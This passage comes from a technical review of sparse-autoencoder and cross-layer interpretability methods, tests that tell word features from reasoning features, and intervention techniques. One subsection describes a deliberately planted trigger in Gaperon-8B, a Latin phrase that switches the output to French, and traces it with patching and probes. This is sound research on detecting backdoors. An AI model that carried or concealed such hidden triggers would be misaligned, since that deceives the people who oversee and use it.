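
x̂(l) = D(l) · z + c(l)

S is a rule such as BatchTopK, and b and c(l) are constants. Training minimises the average reconstruction error over the layers.

Unlike the multi-layer SAE, a crosscoder can follow a feature whose direction changes. Suppose "bench" is represented by (3, 4) at one layer and (4, −3) at the next. A single latent with encoder weights (0.6, 0.8) at the first layer and (0.8, −0.6) at the second has an activation of 5 + 5 = 10. With decoder weights (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.3), it rebuilds both vectors exactly. Two single-layer SAEs would need two latents, with nothing to connect them. Barez and colleagues describe removing such duplicates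 as the main benefit for tracing a model's computation, because a feature can then skip the layers that leave it unchanged.

The single activation is also the main weakness for a scan. If the feature is present at the first layer but absent from the second, where the vector is (0, 0), the activation is 5. The crosscoder then rebuilds the vectors as (1.5, 2) and (2, −1.5), which is wrong at both layers, and the activation does not show which layer had the feature. Lawson and colleagues considered a similar design and rejected it for this reason.

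Researchers have usually judged a latent's range by the lengths of the directions it writes at each layer. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, show that this is misleading. They trained crosscoders on eight places in the middle layers of four models. To see which layers a latent depends on, they set one layer's input to zero at a time and measured the relative change in its activation:

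functional coherence = sum of the changes / largest change

If removing three layers changes a latent by 80%, 60% and 20% and removing the others does nothing, its coherence is 1.6 / 0.8 = 2. The maximum for eight layers is 8. The latents' average coherence was above 7 when calculated from the lengths of their written directions, but their functional coherence was only about 2, so most of them behaved almost like single-layer latents.

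A crosscoder has about as many parameters as a set of SAEs with one for each layer. Demou and colleagues used the latents of both to classify texts by things like topic and language. The crosscoder's average F1 score was 13 to 18 points below that of single-layer SAEs on three of the four models, and slightly above it on GPT-2 small.

Demou and colleagues' version ties the layers' weights together and hides random layers during training, so that a latent relying on one layer is penalized. This roughly doubled functional coherence and raised the F1 scores above those of the single-layer SAEs. Latents that drew on many layers tended to respond to concepts such as US states and cities, while those that drew on one layer responded to features such as digits and closing brackets. If that pattern holds more widely, detectors for a single written form may be among the features that shared latents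 handle worst. They trained each version only once per model.

### RouteSAE

RouteSAE, the shared SAE that Shi and colleagues tested with an activation threshold of 15, reads one layer per token. A small router adds up the vectors from the middle half of the layers, multiplies the sum by a learned matrix R, and turns the result into probabilities:

p = softmax(R · (x(1) + … + x(L)))

The SAE then receives the vector from the most probable layer, multiplied by that layer's probability. Training adjusts the router and the SAE together. The router adds very few parameters, so RouteSAE is much smaller than a crosscoder. Because each activation comes from a known layer, a researcher can change the feature at that layer.

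On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active latents, RouteSAE yielded 22.5% more interpretable features than ordinary SAEs, and its interpretability score was 22.3% higher. A version that picked layers at random sometimes yielded even more features and had the second-highest interpretability score, after RouteSAE. A good part of the gain may therefore come from training on several layers rather than from the router's choices.

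Choosing one layer per token is a serious restriction when locating a word. If the "bench" feature is strongest at layer 5 but the router picks layer 10 because of something else in the vector, the SAE never receives the layer 5 vector. Multiplying by the router's probability also affects whether an activation passes a threshold. An activation of 20 becomes about 18 at a probability of 0.9 and about 12 at 0.6, so only the first passes a threshold of 15. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not yet well suited to finding features that span layers.

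### Cross-layer transcoders

Transcoders, which imitate feed-forward networks, also have a cross-layer version, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. In it, a latent reads the stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training them, describes the design. Leaving out constants, the output at layer m is approximately

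m(m) ≈ D(1→m) · z(1) + D(2→m) · z(2) + … + D(m→m) · z(m)

where z(l) holds the activations of the latents that read layer l, and D(l→m) holds the directions they write at layer m. If several layers in a row reinforce "bench", one latent can represent all of that work. A single-layer SAE would only show the feature getting stronger, without connecting the increase to the layer that first detected the word.

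A model with 32 layers needs 528 decoders with this method, compared with 32 for ordinary transcoders. The approximation may also leave out intermediate steps. For example, a latent at layer 3 that writes directly to layer 10 can give the right output even if the model passes through several steps in between.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared the two kinds on an image model. They performed very similarly when they replaced the model's feed-forward networks, and both got worse when they replaced all layers at every position. Only the cross-layer kind could show how much one layer contributed to another, which is a reason to use it for tracing a computation. The comparison gives little reason to expect it to produce better detectors for words.

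*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) proposes linking features across layers during training. It starts at the last layer, training features to predict the model's output, then works backwards, training each layer's features to predict those of the next. This should favour features that matter for the output, but it may leave out a word detector that no later layer uses, which someone scanning the stream would want to find.

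### When one layer is enough

Scanning one layer of a 32-layer model takes one SAE instead of 32 and leaves far fewer features that could match a word by chance. Published sets such as Gemma Scope 2 include their widest SAEs for only a few layers, so there is often little choice but to skip the rest. At their own layer, single-layer SAEs also did as well as the multi-layer SAE and mostly better than standard crosscoders.

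Whether one layer is enough depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) looked for features around the word "wait" that change a model's reasoning when steered. It used only the residual stream after layer 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and of its base model, with a crosscoder that spans the two models instead of several layers. One layer was enough for this purpose because it doesn't matter whether the same features also exist at layer 12. One layer is also enough for a monitor that has to recognise a word or topic, provided that the researcher chooses the layer on separate data.

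Changing a model's behaviour may still work better over several layers. Laptev and colleagues tried to keep Gemma 2 2B from writing about scientific concepts. Weakening related features from the first layer up to a chosen one suppressed the topic with less damage to the text than intervening at a single layer. They tested only one topic in this way.

Scanning only one layer works least well for showing that a feature is absent or where it first appears. In OPT, different layers had neurons for different words, and in Lawson and colleagues' experiments even the same latent was active at different layers for different tokens. If a scan of layer 20 finds no feature for "bench", there may still be one at another layer, or at layer 20 in other sentences. Scanning every third or fourth layer is a reasonable compromise where features last about five layers, as they seem to in the later part of Gemma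 2 2B. There is no such estimate for the model's first ten layers, where matching mostly failed, although single words are usually easiest to read there.

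## Telling a word from a concept: the tests of 2025 and 2026

A scan can find a feature at the right layer without establishing what the feature represents. Suppose a latent is active on "wait" throughout the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The latent may represent backtracking, the decision to drop one approach and try another, or only the word. The two usually occur together in reasoning text, so precision and sensitivity measured on that text alone will be similar in either case.

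*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two sentences that distinguish a latent for the word "wait" from a latent for backtracking. A latent for the word should be active only on "Please wait by the entrance", which involves no backtracking. A latent for backtracking should be active only on "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which describes backtracking without using the word.

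### Choosing features by their words

ReasonScore, the ranking that Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey, comes from Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering. To choose target words, they compared how often each word appears in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and in reference solutions to the same problems. They took the words with the largest difference, removed those that are common in books, and picked ten that signal hesitation, reflection or a change of approach. Each latent then gets the score

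ReasonScore = (share near the words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

The share near the words is the latent's average activation from two tokens before a target word to three tokens after it, divided by the total of these averages for all latents. The share elsewhere is calculated the same way over all other positions. H measures how evenly the latent's activity is spread over the ten words. It is 1 if the latent is equally active around all of them and 0 if it is active around only one. If the latent is equally active around two words, H is 0.30, which reduces the first term to 43% of its full value. A latent that is active only around "wait" can't score above zero, so ReasonScore already excludes the simplest word detectors.

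Galichin and colleagues read examples of each of the 200 highest-scoring latents and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified some of these latents while the model was writing. Amplifying the best one raised the number of correct answers on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 16 to 20 (53.3% to 66.7%). The model's reasoning on these problems was slightly shorter than usual, so the gain didn't come from writing more. Amplifying another latent made the reasoning 14–21% longer on three benchmarks and slightly raised accuracy on each.

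Their best evidence against a word-only explanation is a comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, the base model that the reasoning model was built from. They trained an SAE on the base model with ordinary text, then continued training it with the reasoning model, reasoning text, or both. They checked whether each of the 46 latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Model | Text | Share of the 46 latents found |
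| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 51–60% |

The base model processed the same reasoning text, including every "wait". If the 46 latents only detected words, most of them should have appeared in the base model too.

This is good evidence that the latents depend on training the model to reason, but weaker evidence that they represent reasoning. That training changes what usually follows "wait", so it may also change the vector at the word. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their cosine test can miss a feature whose direction has rotated. Amplifying a latent doesn't show whether it represents reasoning either, because a latent for the word "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, and the word itself may lead the model to check its work.

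### Adding a few words to unrelated text

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the word explanation directly. They used Galichin and colleagues' SAE as well as published SAEs for Gemma and Llama models. But they chose their own candidate features, so their results don't apply directly to the 46 latents.

One test sets three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. The feature must be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

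To find candidates, they took 1,000 excerpts of reasoning and 1,000 of general web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded each latent's highest activation in every excerpt. They ranked the latents by Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

If a latent's highest activation averages 6 on reasoning and 4 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, d is 1. The 100 latents with the highest d became the candidates. Basing d on the highest activation may favour word detectors, because one strong activation on "wait" counts for more than moderate activity through a whole passage.

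For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most and added a few of them to 500 excerpts of web text. They tried eight ways of adding them, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting a short phrase. For each way, they calculated d again, this time between the altered excerpts and 500 unaltered ones, and they classified the candidate by the largest of the eight results. This table shows how many of the 100 candidates fell into each class in the 14 main configurations, which combine three models, several layers and two reasoning datasets.

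| Class | d after adding tokens | Candidates per configuration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25 |
| Context-dependent | Under 0.2, or not significant | 10–55 |

Ma and colleagues ran 22 configurations. In 14 of them, 45–90% of the candidates responded to the added tokens. In the other eight, which used different models or rankings, 43–96% did.

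With 500 excerpts on each side, chance would rarely produce a d of 0.2, even in the best of eight attempts. But 0.2 is a small effect, and a latent that responds slightly to a word could respond mainly to something else. Membership in the token-driven class is much better evidence of word detection, and between a quarter and two thirds of the candidates belong to that class.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the added tokens raised the candidates' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. So the tokens reproduced the strongest activations well, but typical activations stayed lower than on real reasoning.

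Ma and colleagues selected candidates separately on difficult mathematics problems and on general questions. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates were the same, which is further evidence against the idea that these latents track reasoning in general.

### Searching for counterexamples

The added tokens had no clear effect on the context-dependent latents, so Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. Gemini read passages that activated a latent, proposed an explanation for the activation, and wrote two kinds of text to test it: passages that fit the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning.

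The cut-offs depended on the latent's highest activation on reasoning text. If that maximum was 40, a passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample when it activated the latent above 20, and a paraphrase counted as one when it kept the activation below 2. The search ended after three counterexamples of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the latent as a genuine reasoning feature or not.

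None of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations passed, nor did any of the 126 in the others. One latent in Gemma 3 4B was active on reasoning that began with phrases such as "First, I should consider", and also on an account of someone stocking a break room with coffee beans "effectively" and "thoroughly". It was not active when Gemini reworded a problem about stickers as "Jane starts with 7 and gives away 4".

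### Why sparsity may favour the word

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might learn the word instead of the reasoning. They model the vector at a position in reasoning text as

x = a · v + b · g

Here v is the direction of a stable cue such as "wait", and g is the rest of the reasoning, which varies from one passage to the next and is spread at random over n other directions. All the directions are at right angles to each other. The SAE already has a latent for each direction, and its activations minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of their sizes.

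Under these assumptions, every reading shrinks by λ/2, and any reading smaller than λ/2 becomes zero. Suppose a and b are both 5 and λ is 2, so the cut-off is 1. The cue's reading falls from 5 to 4, which preserves 64% of its squared length. The rest of the reasoning has about the same total length, but it is spread over many directions. With 25 directions, a typical reading is 1, equal to the cut-off, and about 15% of the squared length survives. With 100 directions, a typical reading is 0.5, and only about 1% survives.

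The theorem gives an upper limit for this surviving share:

share kept ≤ √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

The limit shrinks exponentially as n grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, where a fixed number of active latents can cover only a vanishing share of the variation. The effect differs from feature absorption, which requires one feature to imply another.

The theorem depends on the assumption that g has no stable part. If a model had a single direction for backtracking that was active however the text expressed it, that direction would be as easy to keep as the one for "wait", and the theorem would predict that an SAE keeps both. So the theorem shows that sparsity favours whatever stays the same across passages, but it doesn't show that only words stay the same. Ma and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for their experiments and note that it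 leaves out how SAEs learn their directions.

### Whether the definition is fair

The three conditions are reasonable for testing a claim that a latent represents reasoning. Such a latent should not activate on a story about coffee beans, and a researcher using it to detect reasoning would want to know if it did.

But some of the counterexamples are less clear than that one. The original version of the sticker problem included the model's plan ("I need to examine the provided numbers"), while the paraphrase only set out the calculation. If the latent represented planning the next step, the paraphrase removed what the latent was supposed to detect. Another passage, which Gemini wrote as an example of text without reasoning, described step by step how to pack fragile china, which is arguably a plan too.

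The search also requires only three counterexamples of each kind, so a latent that is right most of the time could fail. Tian and colleagues found that some latents with very good descriptions still missed at least half of the new texts written to match their own examples. Running the same search on latents whose meaning is undisputed would show how many of them pass.

Ma and colleagues accept that words can be part of how a model reasons. They don't rule out latents that respond to both a word and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many latents. Their study therefore supports only the conclusion that a large difference in activation between reasoning and other text is poor evidence that a latent represents reasoning. The model may still have a feature for backtracking that choosing latents by this difference doesn't find.

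### Training SAEs on longer stretches of text

Several groups have responded by changing what an SAE learns from. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that a standard SAE treats each position as unrelated to earlier ones. In the models they studied, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variation in a vector. Their alternative splits each vector into a part predictable from the context and a part that is new at that position.

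Temporal SAEs, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, still encode one position at a time. A fifth of the latents must rebuild the vector as well as they can on their own, and training rewards them for having similar activations on neighbouring tokens. The remaining latents fill in what is missing. The extra term in the loss is, in one direction,

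−log(e^s(own) / sum of e^s over all candidates)

where s is the cosine between a token's activations and those of a candidate for its neighbour. If s is 0.9 for the true neighbour and 0.1 for a token from another text, the loss is 0.37. If the latents had the same activations everywhere, both cosines would be equal and the loss would be 0.69, so they can't succeed by never changing.

On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, probes identified a question's subject more accurately from these SAEs than from ordinary ones, and these SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well. The unconstrained latents still carried information about parts of speech. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, the SAE got better at identifying which passage a token came from and worse at grammar.

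In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the vectors over a whole conversation turn and train an SAE on the result. In a turn of 100 tokens, a "bench" feature with an activation of 5 on one token averages 0.05, while a topic feature with an activation of 1 on every token averages 1. Averaging therefore removes most of what is specific to single words before the SAE is trained.

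In one example, from a dataset of chatbot conversations, an assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. When Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct read this answer, the turn-averaged SAE had an active latent for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind, while the most active latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand, but they also ran larger comparisons in which a language model judged lists of latent descriptions:

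| Test | Turn-averaged SAE | Ordinary SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking the right turn out of ten | 74% | 95% |
| Preferred as the more complete description | 80% | 20% |

The ordinary SAE's list contained the latents with the highest activation at any single token. Those latents are often tied to particular words, so they make a turn easy to recognise but give less information about its style or purpose. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) summarises the work, reports 77% for the second test and describes the results as preliminary.

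### Backtracking without the word "wait"

Wang and colleagues' SAEs learn from chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The Mean-Chunk version rebuilds the average vector of its input chunk. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, so the exact wording of the input chunk is less useful. Joint-Chunk does both. The researchers trained all three on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and compared them with a BatchTopK SAE and a temporal SAE for the same layer. In a random sample of 1,000 latents from each, a language model classified 34.8% of Mean-Chunk latents as representing a concept that wording alone couldn't explain, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK.

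To test for reasoning, they had a language model write 500 passages for each of five patterns, including backtracking and planning. For each pattern, they used 400 passages to choose one latent per SAE and kept 100 for testing. They set each latent's threshold so that at most 5% of unrelated documents exceeded it. The language model then wrote two new versions of every test passage, one with the same reasoning but none of the usual words, and one with those words but no such reasoning.

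With the cue words removed, the Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66% of the backtracking passages. The BatchTopK and temporal latents detected under 5%, no more than the false positive rate allowed on unrelated text. On the original passages, though, the temporal SAE had the highest detection rate across the five patterns.

Wang and colleagues also report an overall score, which averages how often a latent detects the reasoning in passages without the words and how often it rejects passages with the words but not the reasoning. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, the temporal SAE 25.9%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk between 59.2% and 64.0%. A latent that was never active would score 50%, since it would detect none of the reasoning but reject every passage that lacked it. Both token-level SAEs scored below that, and Joint-Chunk only moderately above it. The temporal SAE's result suggests that making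 latents activate similarly on neighbouring tokens isn't enough to stop them depending on particular words.

The test was harder on the token-level SAEs in one respect. The passages without reasoning had to include words that had most strongly activated the BatchTopK and temporal latents, but not words chosen to mislead the chunk-level latents. Scoring also affects the results, because a document counts as detected if any single token exceeds the threshold, and a long passage gives a token-level latent hundreds of chances to exceed it. When the researchers averaged BatchTopK activations over chunks of 128 tokens, the backtracking latent rejected 24 percentage points more of the misleading passages but detected 31 points fewer of the originals.

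The results come from one layer of one model, and the test used only one latent per pattern from each SAE. A token-level SAE might contain a better latent for backtracking that ranked lower on the original passages. Because the Mean-Chunk latent missed a third of the reworded passages, it would probably not meet Ma and colleagues' definition either.

### Controls for a word scan

For many purposes, a feature for the word itself is what a researcher needs. Someone who wants to know at which layers a model can still identify "school" needs a latent that is active on the word in any context. Such latents are also better for recognising a particular text, as Der and colleagues' matching test shows, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that local details matter in poetry and code. A chunk-level or turn-averaged SAE can't replace them, because its activations don't belong to any one token. Word-level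 latents cause a problem only when a researcher finds one through a word and then names it after a concept.

Two controls can prevent this: the target word in unrelated text, and the meaning without the word. With the original text and a background sample, they give four sets of passages. Here are three invented latents, with the share of passages in which each is active:

| Passages | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
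| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Wait", with backtracking | 92% | 90% | 91% |
| "Wait" in unrelated text | 88% | 7% | 8% |
| Backtracking without "wait" | 6% | 81% | 7% |
| Neither | 4% | 5% | 5% |

All three latents look the same on reasoning text. Latent A responds to the word "wait", and latent B responds to backtracking. Latent C responds to "wait" only when it marks a change of approach, so it is narrower than both a plain word detector and a general backtracking feature. A scan with only one of the two controls would misclassify it as A or B.

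Sentences with "wait" in unrelated text are easy to collect, and they should be in the contrast text from the start so that plain word detectors drop out of the ranking before anyone interprets them. Passages with the meaning but not the word usually have to be written for the purpose, and someone should check that each new version keeps the meaning and doesn't just replace "wait" with "hold on". A 2026 scan of a Gemma model also filters its features by rephrasing. All four sets should have passages of the same length and use the same activation threshold.

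The scan should include both controls at every layer, because how closely latents follow specific words rather than concepts changes with depth. Ma and colleagues measured how much of each latent's activation fell on its 30 strongest tokens in Gemma 3 4B. The share was lowest in the middle layers and higher near both ends. A latent for "wait" at layer 3 and a related one at layer 17 may therefore need different names, even if both are active on every "wait" in the reasoning text.

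## Testing what a scan returns: interventions and a full scan of 2026

A latent that activates on every "wait" and on nothing else detects the word well, but the model may not use it, because information can stay in the residual stream even if no later layer uses it. A researcher has to change the feature while the model runs to find out whether it affects the output.

### Readable but not used

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found a gap of almost 30 layers between where a probe could read a conversation partner's academic level and where that information affected the output. They had Llama 3.3 70B write 28 conversations in which two characters planned a research project. The characters ranged from high-school student to professor and never stated their credentials. Just before the model wrote its next turn, a probe tried to identify which of four academic levels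 the partner had. Its accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 and was close to chance by layer 40.

They then took pairs of conversations that differed only in one character's level and added the difference between their vectors at a single layer. When they added it at layer 8, a probe at the last layer picked up only 1% of the difference. At layer 36 it picked up 86%, and from layer 40 onward more than 90%. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because fewer layers remain to dilute a later change. But late changes also affected the model's predictions more, replacing about one in three of the five most probable next tokens, while changes at layer 8 replaced almost none. The results come from one model and a small set of conversations.

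The problem is older than SAEs. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information from BERT's vectors and checked whether BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with a new probe on what was left until no probe did better than always giving the most common label. Deleting many directions does damage in itself, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

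| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Probes could tell where phrases start, but deleting that information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting a property affected those predictions.

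Elazar and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers, later layers recovered most of it. Removing it at layer 11 of 12 reduced word prediction performance the most, by 41 points, although probes could read part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Tenney and colleagues' probes had placed part of speech in the early layers.

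### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers mainly use three interventions. Ablation removes a feature. For SAE features, it subtracts what they contribute to the vector:

x′ = x − Σ f(i) · d(i), summed over the chosen features

Here f(i) is a feature's activation and d(i) is the direction it writes. If the vector at "bench" is (5, 2.5) and the direction of the feature for that word is (0.6, 0.8), the activation is 5 and ablating the feature leaves (2, −1.5). If ablation changes the output, the output depended on that part of the vector for this input. If it doesn't, the feature may be unused, or another feature or position may supply the same information.

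Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) used ablation to check a truthfulness probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The model was told to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how much a small change in the feature affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

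The researchers counted these flips only because the model kept giving valid answers. An intervention that turns the output into nonsense also changes the answer, but doesn't show what the feature does. However, they had chosen the most effective features partly by their effect on the same statements. When they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%, a much smaller difference.

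Activation patching copies a vector from one run of the model into another. It needs a clean run on the original input, a corrupt run on an input without the relevant information, and a patched run, which is the corrupt run with one vector taken from the clean run. The result is

recovery = (m(patched) − m(corrupt)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupt))

where m measures the output, for example as the score of one token minus that of another. If m is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupt run and 3 in the patched run, recovery is 4 / 5, or 80%. Researchers can also do the reverse and copy a corrupt vector into the clean run. High recovery shows that the vector at this layer and position carries enough information to restore the output. It does not show which feature in the vector is responsible, because patching replaces all of them at once.

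Patching is also a poor guide to where one should change the model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used patching to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model from 2021, and then replaced each fact by editing the weights of a single layer. The correlation between the effect of patching a layer and the success of editing it was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the patching results raised this to only 94.8%.

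Steering adds a feature's direction to the stream:

x′ = x + α · d

With a strength α of 10, the vector (5, 2.5) becomes (11, 10.5), and the activation for "bench" rises from 5 to 15. If the output changes, the direction can influence it, but it may not do so in ordinary use, because an activation of 15 may be far higher than any the model produces without the intervention.

A successful change also doesn't show that the model keeps the information at that location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined an experiment on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. The experiment had used probes to pick out 16 of 1,024 heads for truthfulness. Adding a direction at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same procedure on random heads did little. But when Wang and Veitch trained the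 best possible change for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. They also changed 24 heads one at a time. Five of these changes were as effective as retraining the whole model for truthfulness, though none of those five heads had a high probe accuracy.

Different interventions can also give different results. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of grammar, steering along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, but patching had an effect at particular layers. The direction that best separates two groups of examples may not be the one that later layers use.

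Zhang and colleagues point out that each intervention usually needs its own run of the model, so researchers leave this step until the end of a scan.

### A language switch that probes missed

Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer language model, has a harmless trigger that its developers planted during training. After a three-word Latin phrase (nine tokens), the model continues an English text in French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced this switch with patching and probes in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They defined m as the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens, and made corrupt runs by replacing the trigger's token vectors with random noise.

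With only the vector at the last position restored, most of the rise in recovery came between layers 3 and 7. In those layers, attention gathers the information about the trigger into the last position, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. Corrupting the last position removed the switch at every layer. From layer 28 on, corrupting the other eight trigger positions made little difference, so a scan of the late layers at those eight tokens would miss the signal.

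Probes gave different results. Kulumba and colleagues trained one per layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences, and these probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. After the trigger, however, the model carried a signal to write French that the probes missed in most of the middle and late layers. They gave French a probability near zero there, most clearly in layers 17 to 26. The probability rose to almost 1 only at the last layer, where the feed-forward network accounted for about 62% of the switch.

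The researchers suggest that the signal is at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. This is less certain than the existence of the signal because, as they acknowledge, the model had no stable French direction to compare it with from layer 16 to layer 29.

The results also depended on the type of corruption. In 6 of 10 test cases, random noise made the model write degenerate text, such as repeated characters, instead of English. The researchers repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. Recovery changed by only about 3 points at layers 7, 15 and 31, but rose from 1% to 47% at layer 3. With either method, corrupting the last position could produce nonsense, because the model also uses that vector for everything else about the next token.

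### Pain and pleasure in a number game

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. They instructed it to get as many points as possible. In some prompts they added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and in others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They defined m as the score of "2" minus the score of "3", which averaged 1.25. They examined the first 16 of the model's 42 layers.

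At the last position of the prompt, probes separated pain from pleasure perfectly (AUC 1.00) from the first or second layer on. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompts contain the words "pain" and "pleasure", and a classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 0.74. Bianco and Shiller also scored the probes on the prompts used to train them, so they treat the figures as descriptive.

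For the interventions, they used the direction from the average pain vector to the average pleasure vector. These are the results for the residual stream after layer 15:

| Intervention | Change in m |
| --- | --- |
| Steering towards pleasure, strength 200 | +0.94 |
| Steering towards pain, strength 200 | −1.56 |
| Steering either way, strength up to 2 | About 0 |
| Ablating the direction | −0.125 |
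| Replacing the vector with a group average | 0.00 |

Steering in the direction that separates "2" from "3" in the output matrix changed m by almost 50 at the same strength, so the weak results were not due to a faulty setup. The pain–pleasure direction had its largest effect at the attention output of layer 14, where it changed m by about 2 either way. The effect was reversed at layer 13, where steering towards pleasure made the model less inclined to choose 2.

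Bianco and Shiller conclude that the direction can influence the choice at the later sites they tested. Since ablation had a small effect and patching had no effect at layer 15, there is little evidence that the model relies on it there. Most of the decision could take place in the 26 layers they left out.

Probes and interventions partly agreed in both studies. In Gaperon, both methods found a signal for French at the last layer. In Gemma, probes read the intensity of pain or pleasure best from the outputs of attention and feed-forward networks, and an attention output was also the best place to steer. The methods also disagreed, in ways that show a scan based only on decodability can err in either direction. In Gaperon, probes missed a signal that the model depended on, and in Gemma they found one so early that it may have reflected little more than the words in the prompt.

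### Which features will steer

A scan for a word often returns several similar features, and their activations may not show which ones affect the output. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), features whose top logit-lens tokens match their effect on the model's text steer much better than features whose top tokens match the text that activates them. A token scan selects features by what activates them, so it may favour features that steer poorly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the features with the highest activation statistics was not best, and that adding related features produced by feature splitting could help.

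In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic described two features in similar middle layers that both respond to "green". Their strongest examples look alike, and both raise the scores of tokens for "green". When the model had to name the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. The effects differed because the first feeds into later features for naming colours, and the second into later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the question asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

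The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature steered the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different kinds of information. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would give 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
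| Strongest examples and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Ranking from the strongest examples alone was barely better than guessing. Adding information about later features helped, but even with all the information, the ranking was far from reliable. The sample was also small, at ten groups, and Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

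### A full scan of Gemma 3 4B

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) combined most of the steps described so far in one scan to study how a chat model represents who is speaking. The model, Gemma 3 4B, answers by default as a helpful character that researchers call the Assistant. It can also play a persona that the user assigns, or write a story with characters it invents. The scan looked for features that distinguish these three settings.

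| Setting | Content | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | 100 everyday passages × 25 emotions × 3 targets | 7,500 |
| Roleplay | The same combinations for each of 4 personas | 30,000 |
| Story | 200 everyday concepts × 25 emotions | 5,000 |

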